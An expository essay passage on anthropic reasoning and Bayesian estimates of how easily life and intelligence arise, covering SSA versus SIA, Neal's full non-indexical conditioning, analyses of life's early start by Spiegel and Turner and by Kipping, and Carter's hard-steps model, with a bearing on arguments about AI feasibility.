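Neal thinks the presumptuous philosopher is less absurd than he seems. If two theories imply the same size of universe but different densities of observers, Neal thinks it is right to favour the theory with more observers. If they imply different sizes, he thinks the example supports no clear conclusion. N and H differ on density, so on his view SIA gives the right result here.

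### SSA and the choice of observer class

SSA avoids these conclusions, but its answers depend on who belongs to the observer class. If the class in God's Coin Toss contained only people who had learned that they were in one of the first ten rooms, every member would be in your position whichever way the coin fell, so the probability of heads would stay at 1/2 instead of rising to 100/101.

Neal shows where the dependence comes from. Take two hypotheses, A and B, that are equally likely at the start. Write C<sub>A</sub> for the number of observers in the class if A is true, D<sub>A</sub> for the number who have exactly your evidence, and likewise for B. Under SSA, the odds of A to B are:

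(D<sub>A</sub> / C<sub>A</sub>) : (D<sub>B</sub> / C<sub>B</sub>)

Changing the class changes C<sub>A</sub> and C<sub>B</sub>, and usually the answer too. SIA multiplies the two sides by C<sub>A</sub> and C<sub>B</sub>, which leaves D<sub>A</sub> : D<sub>B</sub>, so the class no longer matters as long as it includes everyone who might have had your evidence.

The choice of class can greatly affect what our existence tells us about the evolution of intelligence. If the class contains only evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether N or H is true, so our existence favours neither hypothesis. But suppose the class also includes simpler animals, which live in large numbers on every living planet. A fair share of planets with animals also have beings like us under N, but almost none do under H, so under H a random member of the class would almost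 certainly be an animal on a planet without intelligence. The fact that we are not such animals would then favour N by a factor not far from 10<sup>1000</sup>, about as much as under SIA.

Bostrom compares choosing an observer class to choosing a prior. Neal rejects the comparison because a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas a choice of class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who counts. He doesn't think such a judgement should affect anyone's factual beliefs.

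He also has a test that exposes a problem with narrow classes. In the coin toss example, suppose God also creates ten visitors, whichever way the coin lands, and sends each to a different room. After heads, every occupant gets a visitor. After tails, only 10 in 1,000 do. An occupant whose class contains only occupants, and who gets a visitor, will favour heads by 100 to 1. The visitor, whose class contains only visitors, was certain to be sent to an occupant either way, and so stays at even odds. The two will still disagree after telling each other everything they know.

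If both use the class of all occupants and visitors, they agree on odds of 50.5 to 1 for heads. If both accept SIA, they can each keep the narrow class and still agree on even odds. So SSA can pass Neal's test, but only if you know in advance everyone you ought to agree with.

### Using all the evidence

Neal's own proposal does without both rules. He would have each of us condition on everything we know, including every detail of our memories, and treat it as the fact that somebody with exactly those memories exists. He calls this **full non-indexical conditioning**. ("Indexical" information is information about which observer you are, as opposed to what the universe contains.)

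He illustrates it with an experiment in which researchers recruit between 1 and 20 people, with each number equally likely. Each subject sits alone, tosses a coin three times and records the results. You are one of them, and you get heads, tails, tails. What should you now think about the number of subjects?

The researchers recruited someone with your age, hair colour, schooling and tastes, and each extra subject is another chance of recruiting exactly such a person. The probability of each group size is therefore proportional to the size, rising from 0.5 per cent for one subject to 9.5 per cent for twenty. It would be a mistake to consider only that somebody recorded heads, tails, tails, which would give 0.9 per cent for one subject and 6.9 per cent for twenty.

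The same reasoning applies to planets. If a universe contains M observers and each has a tiny chance ε of having exactly your memories, the probability that somebody has them is about Mε. A hypothesis with a thousand times as many observers makes your evidence a thousand times as probable. Neal therefore gets the same results as SIA, including its strong preference for N over H, without a special rule about existence or an observer class.

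The approximation fails if the universe is so large that someone with your memories would almost certainly exist under either hypothesis. Both likelihoods are then close to 1, so the preference for N disappears. Neal sets aside universes that large for most of his argument. A lifetime of memories is so detailed that ε may be far smaller than 10<sup>−1000</sup>, so a universe could be large enough to produce observers under H and still small enough for Neal's method to work.

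### The prisoner and the firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example challenges the idea that selection effects cancel evidence. A squad of expert marksmen fires at a prisoner, and every one of them misses. Most people think the prisoner should suspect that they missed on purpose, rather than conclude that there is nothing to explain because he would not be there to wonder about it if they had hit him.

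If each of twelve marksmen accidentally misses one time in a hundred, their target has a 10<sup>−24</sup> chance of surviving a genuine attempt to kill him. If they meant to miss, his chance is close to 1. His survival therefore favours a plot by a factor of 10<sup>24</sup>. But if he first takes it as given that he is alive, both likelihoods become 1 and his survival no longer favours either explanation, just as with N and H.

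Philosophers have debated the fishing-net example mainly because of the fine-tuning argument, which holds that the laws of physics suit life so well that someone must have designed them. Elliott Sober objects that we could not have observed laws that ruled us out. In a passage quoted in *Elliot Sober’s Objection to the Fine-Tuning Argument* (2013), he compares our position to that of someone who catches only fish over ten inches long. The catch seems to suggest that the lake has no smaller fish, until the person learns that the net has ten-inch holes and could not have caught them.

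Jonathan Weisberg replied in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) that Sober's view would force him to reject plainly correct inferences, such as the prisoner's. He thinks Sober confuses what a person should treat as background when working out likelihoods. Weisberg argues that the firing-squad case involves no selection effect and that our observation of fine-tuning is informative too. According to the forum discussion *Does probability refute evolution?*, Sober's 2018 book *The Design Argument* still holds that the firing-squad reply does not carry over to fine-tuning.

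In an exchange with the philosopher Michael Huemer on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect a plot only because he has independent reason to believe that people rarely survive firing squads. We have no comparable record for planets, so we don't know how surprising our own existence is.

Another difference seems more important for the evolution of intelligence. The prisoner existed before the shots, so he could have picked himself out, predicted that he would probably die, and been surprised to survive. Nobody could have picked out the Earth four billion years ago and asked whether this planet in particular would succeed. If someone had, its success would be strong evidence against H. We pick it out only because we live here, and under H there may be some successful planet whose inhabitants do the same.

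The firing squad example shows that selection doesn't automatically cancel evidence, since a person can learn from an event even if he could not have observed the alternative. But the example doesn't settle whether our existence counts against H, because that depends on whether we may treat ourselves as people who might have failed to exist. SSA and SIA differ on this question.

### How hard this makes intelligence

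With a uniform prior over p, the chance that a living planet produces intelligence, Laplace's estimate of p after one success is 2/3. This is still correct under SIA, because the number of observers is proportional to p. Neal's method gives the same figure as long as the universe isn't too large. Under SSA, if the observer class is evolved intelligent beings and the universe is large enough to contain some for any plausible p, the likelihood is about 1 whatever p is, so the estimate stays at the prior's 1/2. In that case, a forecaster who thought intelligence was probably a fluke should still think so, unless other evidence, such as when humans evolved or how clever other animals are, suggests otherwise.

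In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers says he is fairly sympathetic to SIA, but selection effects raise enough doubt about the evolutionary argument that he gives it only a secondary role. He now relies mainly on the argument that engineers could one day copy a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. This argument doesn't depend on how lucky evolution was.

Even if we knew p, it wouldn't be enough to tell us how easily engineers could build intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that the evolutionary argument can't itself give us confidence in the ingenuity of AI researchers, and that if we had enough of that confidence, we wouldn't need the argument. Intelligence might also be rare for reasons that wouldn't affect engineers, such as asteroids sterilising most planets before brains can evolve.

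A high p would not show that the path to intelligence is smooth, either. Shulman and Bostrom's "non-hard" hypothesis includes a smooth path, but SIA supports only the claim about how many planets evolve intelligence. If brains everywhere improved slowly for hundreds of millions of years and then almost always made a sudden leap, there would be as many observers as if the path were smooth, so SIA would favour both hypotheses equally.

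## How far does the choice of prior decide the answer?

Our existence guarantees that life and intelligence arose on our planet, but not that life arose early. Evidence from rocks and genes suggests that life began within a few hundred million years of the Earth becoming habitable, and many people conclude that life starts easily. In Physics World, the astrophysicist Charley Lineweaver calls the early date probably the best data we have on how common life is elsewhere, and says it "deserves to be squeezed as much as possible".

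The origin of life is the best-studied case of estimating a rate from one event on one planet. Astronomers have worked on it for over twenty years, and their methods also apply to intelligence.

### The chance of so early a start

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, treat the origin of life as a process with a constant rate of λ per billion years. The chance that life begins within a time Δt after a planet becomes habitable is then 1 − e<sup>−λΔt</sup>.

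They then correct for selection. Evolution needs time to get from the first cells to anyone who can ask about them. If it needs at least a billion years, then on a planet 4.5 billion years old, only life that began in the first 3.5 billion years could have produced such people by now. Let Δt<sub>1</sub> be the time from when the Earth became habitable to the oldest evidence of life, and Δt<sub>2</sub> the time from when it became habitable to this deadline. Among planets where life met the deadline, the fraction where it began as early as it did here is:

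P(early start | λ) = (1 − e<sup>−λΔt<sub>1</sub></sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−λΔt<sub>2</sub></sup>)

This is the likelihood of our evidence. The denominator makes the correction by conditioning on the fact that we live on a planet that met the deadline, as SSA does if the observer class is evolved intelligent beings.

If λ is very high, life starts almost at once everywhere, so the likelihood is close to 1. If λ is very low, 1 − e<sup>−λΔt</sup> is almost exactly λΔt, so λ cancels and the likelihood is about Δt<sub>1</sub>/Δt<sub>2</sub>. This is because, when life rarely starts, a start that meets the deadline is about equally likely to come at any moment before it.

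The Bayes factor for a very high rate over a very low one is therefore about Δt<sub>2</sub>/Δt<sub>1</sub>. Between two very low rates it is 1. An average wait of a trillion years explains the early start about as well as an average wait of 10<sup>30</sup> years, so if life is rare, the evidence can't show how rare it is.

Spiegel and Turner work through several scenarios, with times in billions of years:

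| Scenario | Δt<sub>1</sub> | Δt<sub>2</sub> | Bayes factor for a high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 0.01 | 3.0 | 300 |
| Optimistic | 0.2 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Conservative | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

By one convention, a Bayes factor below 10 gives no strong reason to prefer either hypothesis. Only the hypothetical scenario, in which life began within 10 million years of the Earth becoming habitable, is far above that, and Spiegel and Turner stress that there is no direct evidence for it. One can get the conservative figures by assuming either that life could begin only while the Earth was young or that evolution needs at least 3.1 billion years to produce people.

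Even these factors may be too high. Spiegel and Turner assume that any start before the deadline was equally likely to lead to us. If an earlier start gave evolution a better chance, we would expect to see an early start whatever the rate, and we would learn less from it. Flambaum argues in *Comment on “Does the rapid appearance of life on Earth suggest…”* that we should also expect an early start if evolution then had to get through about ten crucial steps.

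### Three priors and one likelihood

Spiegel and Turner need a prior for λ to turn the likelihood into a probability, and they try three. In the optimistic scenario, which allows rates of up to 1,000 per billion years, a prior uniform in λ gives a 0.1 per cent chance that the rate is below one per billion years. Updating on the evidence lowers that chance to about 0.01 per cent. A prior uniform in the average wait, between a million and a trillion years, puts the same chance at 99.9 per cent, and updating lowers it only to about 99.4 per cent. Each posterior stays close to its prior, so the two priors lead to opposite conclusions.

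The early start multiplies the odds on a fast rate by six to eight under both of these priors, so the evidence is no weaker than it is under the others. It makes no practical difference because the prior odds were already about a thousand to one for or against a fast rate.

Spiegel and Turner prefer the log-uniform prior, because we don't know even the order of magnitude of λ. With rates between 10<sup>−3</sup> and 10<sup>3</sup> per billion years, they report a 12 per cent posterior probability that λ is below one. (Integrating their formula with the values they print gives about 9 per cent, which makes little difference to the argument.) But this prior needs a lowest rate, and nobody knows what it should be. They consider three, which correspond roughly to life arising once per 200 stars, once per galaxy and once in the observable universe. The same integration gives:

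| Lowest rate allowed (per billion years) | Chance that λ is below 1, before | Chance that λ is below 1, after |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−3</sup> (once per 200 stars) | 50% | 9% |
| 10<sup>−11</sup> (once per galaxy) | 79% | 24% |
| 10<sup>−22</sup> (once in the observable universe) | 88% | 38% |

The early start multiplies the odds on a fast rate by 10 to 12 in every row, so the differences in the last column come almost entirely from the prior. Each power of ten added to the bottom of the range carries the same prior weight, and the likelihood there never falls below 1/15. If the lowest rate is 10<sup>−36</sup>, slow rates are about as probable as fast ones, and as the lowest rate approaches zero, the probability of slow rates approaches 1. The highest rate also matters, since lowering it from 1,000 to 10 in the first row raises the 9 per cent to about a third.

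Our existence does limit how low λ, the rate at which life starts on a habitable planet, can be. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), Brewer, Lewis and Goodman multiply the likelihood by the chance that life starts on at least one of the universe's N habitable planets, 1 − e<sup>−NλT</sup>, where T is how long each stays habitable. This all but rules out rates far below 1/(NT), since life would then probably not have begun anywhere. But nobody knows how large N is, because the universe may extend far beyond what we can see. The paper concludes that life's early start on Earth leaves low rates possible.

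### The uniform prior nobody had noticed

Lineweaver and Tamara Davis had earlier reached a much more confident conclusion from similar evidence. Their 2002 paper, *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common…?*, compares the origin of life to a daily lottery with an unknown chance q of winning each day. A gambler is picked at random from a group who have all won at least once within twelve days, and he says that he won within the first three days. From this, Lineweaver and Davis calculate with 95 per cent confidence that q is above 0.12.

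The Earth is like this gambler because it is one of the planets where life has begun, and life began here early. Lineweaver and Davis estimate that life took at most about 600 million years to begin. They conclude, again with 95 per cent confidence, that life arises on more than 13 per cent of planets that are like the Earth in this respect and older than about a billion years.

Lineweaver and Davis's *On the Nonobservability of Recent Biogenesis* (2003) corrects for selection by drawing no inference from the fact that life began on Earth, only from how quickly it did. But a likelihood alone can't give 95 per cent confidence that q, the probability that life begins on a planet like Earth, is above some value. That also requires a prior. Spiegel and Turner point out that Lineweaver and Davis had implicitly used a prior uniform in q, and that their optimism came almost entirely from it.

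Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, had made the same criticism. He notes that a uniform prior treats q as equally likely to fall between 0.49 and 0.51 as between 0 and 0.02, and so gives almost no weight to values such as one in a million. This is a strong assumption about unknown chemistry, though it may be reasonable for a lottery.

The gambler's case shows how much the answer depends on the prior. If we keep everything he said but use a log-uniform prior for q, from one in a million to 1, the 95 per cent lower limit falls from 0.12 to about 1 in 400,000, close to the bottom of the prior's range.

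### Adding intelligence to the model

In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping tried to learn more by modelling life and intelligence together. Spiegel and Turner had assumed fixed values for the minimum time that evolution needs. Kipping gives intelligence its own unknown rate, separate from life's, and estimates both rates from the Earth's history. In his model, intelligence can't begin until life has, and both must arrive within the **habitable window**, the period in which a planet can support the kind of life in question.

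His window opens 4.404 billion years ago, because crystals of that age show that the Earth already had an atmosphere and liquid water. It closes about 0.9 billion years from now, for a total length of T = 5.304 billion years. By then the brightening sun will have sped up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, until plants die and animals run out of oxygen. Intelligence arrives today, near the end of the window. Undisputed microfossils show that life began no later than 0.939 billion years after the window opened, and disputed carbon deposits would lower that limit to 0.304 billion.

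Kipping's main result compares fast and slow origins of life, assuming for the moment that intelligence is slow. If life is slow too, and both events fitted into the window, then every pair of waits that adds up to less than T is about equally likely. On a graph with one wait along each axis, these pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2. Life had begun by time t at the latest, so the first wait is between 0 and t. We know when intelligence arrived but not exactly when life did, so the second wait is uncertain by t as well. Earth's history therefore falls in a small square of area t² inside the triangle, and the probability of this is 2t²/T².

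If life is fast, only the wait for intelligence is left to chance, and the probability is t/T. Dividing one by the other gives a Bayes factor for fast life of:

T / 2t

The factor comes to 8.7 with the disputed carbon and 2.8 with the microfossils. In the second case, a small corner of the square lies outside the triangle, which changes the answer slightly. The factor goes up if intelligence is not as slow as assumed, so Kipping treats these numbers as minimums. They do not depend on the prior.

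Kipping's Bayes factors are the same for everyone because they compare two extremes and leave open how probable each was to begin with. A person who starts at 1,000 to 1 against fast life and applies the factor of 8.7 ends up at about 115 to 1 against. People with different priors can therefore agree on the factor and still disagree about whether life starts easily.

### Can a prior be objective?

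Kipping also needs a prior for anything beyond these comparisons. He rejects all three of Spiegel and Turner's. Each is a power law, with density proportional to λ<sup>n</sup>, and someone has to choose a highest and lowest rate for each.

Kipping first tries to choose the lowest and highest rates by rule. If Earth's history were replayed many times, the event would happen within the window in some fraction f of the replays. He asks for a prior that is "fair", meaning that f is as likely to be above one half as below it, and "unbiased", meaning that the average of f is one half. These conditions lead him to the log-uniform prior and fix the highest rate once the lowest is known. With a lowest rate of 10<sup>−3</sup> per billion years, for example, the highest must be about 17. But the conditions don't fix the lowest rate, and the results still depend on it.

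He therefore puts a prior on f directly. Jeffreys' prior, which we used earlier for one success in one trial, has density proportional to 1/√(f(1 − f)). Because f runs from 0 to 1, he doesn't have to choose limits. Jeffreys' and Haldane's priors are both fair and unbiased, but Haldane's gives a posterior with an infinite total.

Jeffreys' prior removes the arbitrary choice of a cutoff, but it isn't neutral, because it needs no cutoff only by making extremely low rates very improbable. It gives values of f below one in a million only a 0.06 per cent chance, while a log-uniform prior on rates from 10<sup>−22</sup> to 10<sup>3</sup> gives them about 61 per cent. Someone who suspects that life was a freak event would not accept 0.06 per cent as a description of ignorance.

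Kipping uses this prior to estimate the rate at which intelligence evolves. Intelligence took more than three billion years to appear after life did, which rules out very fast rates. He therefore compares slow rates, at which intelligence would typically take much longer to evolve than it did on Earth, with the average over all possible rates. The Bayes factor for slow rates is about 1.6 with Jeffreys' prior and 1.5 with a prior uniform in f. He summarises this as 3:2 odds that intelligence would rarely evolve again.

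These odds are weak evidence. Unlike the 8.7, they depend on the prior, because they use an average over all rates that changes with the prior. They also concern only how long intelligence takes to arrive. The model treats that arrival as instantaneous, so it can't show whether the change was abrupt.

### An earlier date for life

Five years later, Kipping raised his estimate in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025). ("Abiogenesis" is the origin of life from non-living matter.) The paper uses a new date for the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all known life descends. Biologists had compared genes that were duplicated before this ancestor lived, calibrated the comparison with fossils and isotopes, and concluded that the ancestor lived about 4.2 billion years ago. Life must have begun even earlier, so t is about 0.2 billion years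 and T/2t rises to 13, above the conventional threshold of 10 for strong evidence.

Kipping checks whether other assumptions could bring the factor back down. If the biosphere lasts another 1.8 billion years instead of 0.9, the factor is about 15, and its lowest value over all possible lifespans is 11.3. It would still be at least 10.0 if an unknown civilisation had existed 535 million years ago, at the start of complex animal life. If life began on Mars and then travelled here, the factor could fall to 9.0.

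He cautions that the new date may not survive scrutiny and that conditions like the early Earth's may be rare. Life could then be rare even if it starts quickly wherever those conditions occur.

The factor depends heavily on the ancestor's age, because t is a small difference between two very old and uncertain dates. Kipping's 68 per cent interval for the factor runs from 9.9 to 18.4, so it includes values just below the threshold. The factor would be about 8 if the ancestor lived 4.09 billion years ago and about 36 if it lived 4.33 billion years ago, the two ends of the 95 per cent interval for its age.

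The model also assumes that life could have begun at any time in the window. Lineweaver and Davis had worried about this assumption in their own analysis, because if the heavy bombardment of the young Earth somehow helped life to form, life had to begin early or not at all. If life could begin only in the first 0.9 billion years, as in one of Spiegel and Turner's conservative scenarios, Kipping's calculation gives a factor of about 4 instead of 13.

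Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, also finds a Bayes factor above 10 in favor of life arising quickly, but he bases this on the fact that life exists on Earth. He agrees that the early date alone proves nothing, because of selection effects. But he thinks we should assess how probable life on Earth was before it began, just as we would assess how probable three heads in a row was before anyone tossed the coin.

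Whitmire then argues that the time life needs depends on chemistry, whereas the habitable window depends on the sun, so there is no reason for the two to be similar. Radioactive half-lives are likewise unrelated to the Earth's orbital period, and only 38 of about 3,000 known half-lives are within a factor of ten of it. Life should therefore typically need either much less time than the window or much more. If it needs much more, he puts the chance of life on a given planet below one in ten, which is where his Bayes factor comes from.

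The figure of 10 therefore follows from what Whitmire means by "much more". If slow life had one chance in 10<sup>1000</sup>, the same method would give a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup>. His argument depends on whether we may imagine picking out the Earth before life began, which is the question that separated the prisoner's case from ours. Whether or not we may, his point about timescales counts against Kipping's use of Jeffreys' prior. On a logarithmic scale of rates, that prior is highest at an average wait of about 3.3 billion years, so it favours the kind of coincidence between the timescales of chemistry and the sun that Whitmire thinks we have no reason to expect.

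### Why early and late events teach different things

Kipping models life and intelligence in the same way, but his results for the two look very different. The early start of life is moderate evidence against slow rates and no evidence against fast ones. The late arrival of intelligence nearly rules out fast rates and provides little evidence about slow ones.

The evidence on life's origin is compatible with a fast rate, such as an average wait of a million years. We know only that life began before its oldest trace, so it may have taken 200 million years or far less. Intelligence, however, took billions of years to appear. As with the single waiting time discussed earlier, that nearly rules out an average wait as short as 100 million years under any reasonable prior.

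The selection effect limits the evidence against slow rates in both cases, because we would find that the events happened in time however improbable they were. A slow event that did happen in time could have come at almost any point in the time available, so a very early one is a mild coincidence and a late one is unsurprising. This is why the evidence against a slow rate for the origin of life is a factor of about 10, when an ordinary experiment could have given a factor of billions.

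The contrast comes from the dates, not from any special property of life or intelligence. Kipping calculates that if the oldest evidence for life were less than 680 million years old, the same formula would favour a slow origin.

### What a second origin would add

Finding older traces of life on Earth might not help much. Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, compare three ways to learn more about the rate at which life arises: earlier evidence of life, laboratory experiments on how it forms, and a survey of other planets for signs of life. They find that an earlier date can add almost nothing if the time life took to appear is already much shorter than the average wait at the highest rate the prior allows. The survey seems to them the most direct way to measure the rate.

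A second origin of life would be so informative because our existence doesn't guarantee that we would observe one. We had to find life on our own planet, but we could have existed without life also arising independently on Mars or a second time on Earth.

Spiegel and Turner suppose that Mars has the same λ as the Earth and that life arose there within half a billion years of its becoming habitable. The likelihood is then the earlier one multiplied by 1 − e<sup>−0.5λ</sup>. This new factor keeps shrinking as λ falls, without leveling off. It is about 0.4 when λ is one per billion years, 1 in 2,000 when λ is 10<sup>−3</sup>, and 1 in 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> when λ is 10<sup>−22</sup>.

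With the log-uniform prior and the optimistic scenario, the probability that λ is below one is 9, 24 or 38 per cent, depending on whether the lowest rate allowed is 10<sup>−3</sup>, 10<sup>−11</sup> or 10<sup>−22</sup>. One more case would reduce it to about 1 per cent for all three, so the choice of lower limit would hardly matter. Brewer likewise finds that, with only the Earth as evidence, his log-uniform prior gives a posterior that he can't normalise without an upper limit on the average wait. A detection of life elsewhere would remove the need for that limit.

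A planet where life failed to arise would also be informative. If we knew that Mars had been just as suitable as the Earth for that half-billion years and had stayed lifeless, the 9 per cent would rise to nearly three quarters. In practice, we could rarely be so sure that a lifeless planet had been equally suitable.

The same reasoning applies to intelligence. If astronomers found another planet where it had evolved independently, that would be evidence against extremely low rates. Our own case isn't, because we would observe it however low the rate was. The second case would have to be independent, though. If microbes found on Mars shared our ancestry, for example, we would still know of only one origin of life, and the choice of prior would matter as much as before.

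## What does the late arrival of humans say about how hard the path was?

Intelligence appeared on Earth about 4.4 billion years after the planet became habitable. The brightening sun will probably end complex life in roughly another 1.1 billion years, so we arrived about four fifths of the way through the habitable window. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from this timing that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than planets stay habitable. His argument grew into a model for estimating how many improbable steps our evolution required and when they probably happened.

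### Carter's argument

Carter compared the time intelligence took on Earth, the time for which the Earth can support life, and the average time intelligence would take if a planet stayed habitable forever. Shulman and Bostrom, who restate the argument with newer figures, put the first two at about 4 and 5.5 billion years. Nobody knows how to calculate the average. Carter reasoned about it roughly as follows:

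1. Biology determines the average and the physics of the sun determines the window, so there is no reason to expect them to be similar. A prior for the average should cover many orders of magnitude, with little probability near the length of the window.
2. If the average were far shorter than the window, intelligence would normally appear on young planets. Ours is old, which nearly rules this out.
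3. If the average were far longer than the window, most planets would never produce intelligence. The few that did would have to do so within the window, so their inhabitants would see much what we see.
4. What remains is a narrow range of averages near the length of the window and a wide range above it. Most of the probability is in the wide range, so intelligence is probably rare.

For example, a log-uniform prior for the average time, running from a million years to 10<sup>20</sup> years, covers fourteen powers of ten. The one from 1 to 10 billion years has a probability of only 7 per cent. If the late arrival of humans rules out everything below a billion years, eleven powers of ten remain, and ten of them are above 10 billion years. The probability that the average exceeds 10 billion years is then about 91 per cent. But this result depends on the prior's upper limit. If the prior had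 stopped at 100 billion years, the same evidence would have given a probability of 50 per cent.

The third step treats us as a random draw from evolved intelligent beings. This follows SSA with a narrow observer class, so someone who accepts SIA would reject the step.

Some astronomers still estimate the average time to a communicating civilisation directly from the Earth's history. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, assume that the Earth is typical and put the average at about 4 billion years. If Carter's third step is right, we can't infer the average from the Earth's history.

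### Hanson's locks

Carter supposed that a few events account for most of the delay. A **hard step** is a necessary evolutionary step whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. Carter first suggested that there were one or two hard steps, and his candidates were the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

In 1998 Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with an example about locks, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has to open five locks by trying combinations at random, without remembering which ones have failed. The locks have from one to five dials with ten numbers each, so they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Given unlimited time, the hours spent on each lock would usually show which lock was which.

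Now suppose that everyone has only an hour, and that we hear only from people who open all five locks, which about one person in ten thousand will do. In Hanson's example, a successful person takes 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two short times probably belong to the two easiest locks. The other three times are nearly the same, although the average times for those locks differ by a factor of 100. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an average time of a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in successful runs.

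This happens because a very hard lock is about as likely to open in the first minute of the hour as in the last. Making it ten times harder divides its chance of opening in each minute by ten, so fewer people succeed, but their successes are spread over the hour in the same way. The same is true of evolution, so a hard step that took 500 million years on Earth might have an expected wait of 10 billion years or 10<sup>100</sup> years.

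### How many hard steps?

Suppose that intelligence needs n hard steps in a fixed order, with rates λ<sub>1</sub> to λ<sub>n</sub>, and that the window has length T. Because the rates are so low, each step is about equally likely to happen at any moment. The chance that all of them happen in the right order by time t is approximately:

λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>…λ<sub>n</sub> × t<sup>n</sup>/n!

The factor t<sup>n</sup> appears because each step could fall anywhere in the time available, and the n! because only one of the n! possible orders counts. To find how early successful planets finish, we divide by the same expression with T in place of t. The rates cancel, so the answer doesn't depend on how hard the steps are:

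P(finished by t | finished by T) = (t/T)<sup>n</sup>

The average finishing time is therefore nT/(n + 1), which leaves T/(n + 1) of the window unused. The steps are also evenly spaced on average. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average time of the m-th step as mT/(n + 1), but stresses that individual planets can differ a lot from this average.

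Humans appeared 4.4 billion years into the Earth's 5.5-billion-year window, or 0.8 of the way through. With seven hard steps, 21 per cent (0.8<sup>7</sup>) of the planets that produce intelligence would do so this early, as Hanson calculated. The share would be 80 per cent with one hard step and about 1 per cent with twenty.

The 1.1 billion years left over are a fifth of the window, which is the average remainder if there were four hard steps. But the date of our arrival only weakly favours four steps over one or ten, with Bayes factors of 2 and 1.5. It favours four over a hundred by a factor of about 80 million, so we can rule out hundreds of steps even though we can't tell one from ten.

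Carter's estimate of the number of steps was low because he thought the Earth would stay habitable until the sun left its main phase, about 5 billion years from now. Later climate models shortened that period, which raised the estimates. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites one best fit of four steps, a revised figure of five or six from Carter, and an analysis in which up to twelve remain plausible.

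Shulman and Bostrom think this upper limit partly supports the argument that AI is feasible. Intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve because it needs hundreds of lucky innovations in a row, but the timing of humans' arrival is evidence against that.

The late arrival of humans isn't evidence against a long series of easy steps. A thousand steps that each take 4.4 million years on average would take 4.4 billion years, give or take about 140 million, and nearly every planet like ours would complete them. Carter's only objection would be that the total is close to the length of the habitable window only by coincidence.

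### The last six million years

The model also limits how many hard steps can fall in a short period. Suppose the last of the n steps happened at time t. The other n − 1 are then scattered at random over the time before it, so the expected number in the final stretch of length δ is:

(n − 1) × δ/t

With n = 7 and δ = 6 million years, this is about 0.008 if evolution had 4.4 billion years, or 0.009 if it had 4 billion. So if the last hard step happened in the human line after it split from the chimpanzee line, the chance that another did too is below 1 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened since the split. Even with twelve hard steps in total, the expected number of others since the split is 0.015.

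The bound allows one hard step of any difficulty, and any number of easy ones. (It therefore limits how often the human line needed extraordinary luck, but not how large the effects of any step were.)

There may have been no hard step between chimpanzees and humans. A comment in the forum discussion *Computation complexity of AGI design* points out that hard steps should be spread evenly over time, which fits badly with the intuition that the hard step to intelligence came that late. If the step became possible only when apes appeared, about 25 million years ago, it took at most 25 million years, whereas hard steps typically take hundreds of millions. With seven hard steps, the chance that the last would take so little time is about 3 per cent. The comment suggests that intelligence has a "hard" component, which appeared earlier by luck, and an "easy" one, which natural selection could then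 improve quickly.

Human evolution could have depended on a kind of luck that its timing wouldn't reveal. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that the first design to appear takes over and only a few designs can be developed into human-level intelligence. Most planets would then be permanently stuck with an unsuitable design. The lucky ones would reach intelligence on the usual schedule, so their inhabitants couldn't tell from the dates that they had been lucky.

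### Lost steps and uncertain endings

The basic model assumes that steps are never undone. But an asteroid could wipe out the only organisms that carry an innovation. Successful planets would then tend to be those that completed the steps before a disaster struck. The title of *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* describes this effect.

Suppose disasters that end all life on a planet strike once every billion years on average. The chance of escaping them for t billion years is e<sup>−t</sup>, which favours planets that finish early. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish as early as the Earth did rises from 21 per cent to 50 per cent. The basic model can therefore underestimate the number of steps. Shulman and Bostrom think plausible rates of catastrophe undermine the model much less than one might expect, because planets that go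 a long time without a disaster are also far more likely to complete hard steps. Such disasters don't affect the bound on the last six million years, because they change when planets finish but not how the earlier steps are spread over the time before that.

Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, model life as able to fall back from any stage to a simpler one. But in one scenario they assume that habitable planets usually need about 4.5 billion years to reach a space age, so they too treat the Earth's history as typical.

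The end of the window is also uncertain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues expect complex life to last another 0.8 to 1.3 billion years, while other estimates run to 1.9 billion. If 0.8 billion years remain, five or six hard steps fit best, and 31 per cent of successful planets with seven steps would finish as early as we did. If 1.9 billion years remain, two steps fit best, and the share of seven-step planets finishing that early falls to 8 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom treat a billion years as an upper bound for the Earth, because something else might have ended the window sooner if humans had not evolved. Planets orbiting slightly smaller stars may stay habitable for billions of years longer.

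### Estimating how hard the steps were

Most researchers who use the model assume that the steps are hard and estimate how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead choose four transitions and estimate how hard they were: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants), the origin of sex, and the arrival of intelligence with language. In their model, each transition has its own unknown average waiting time.

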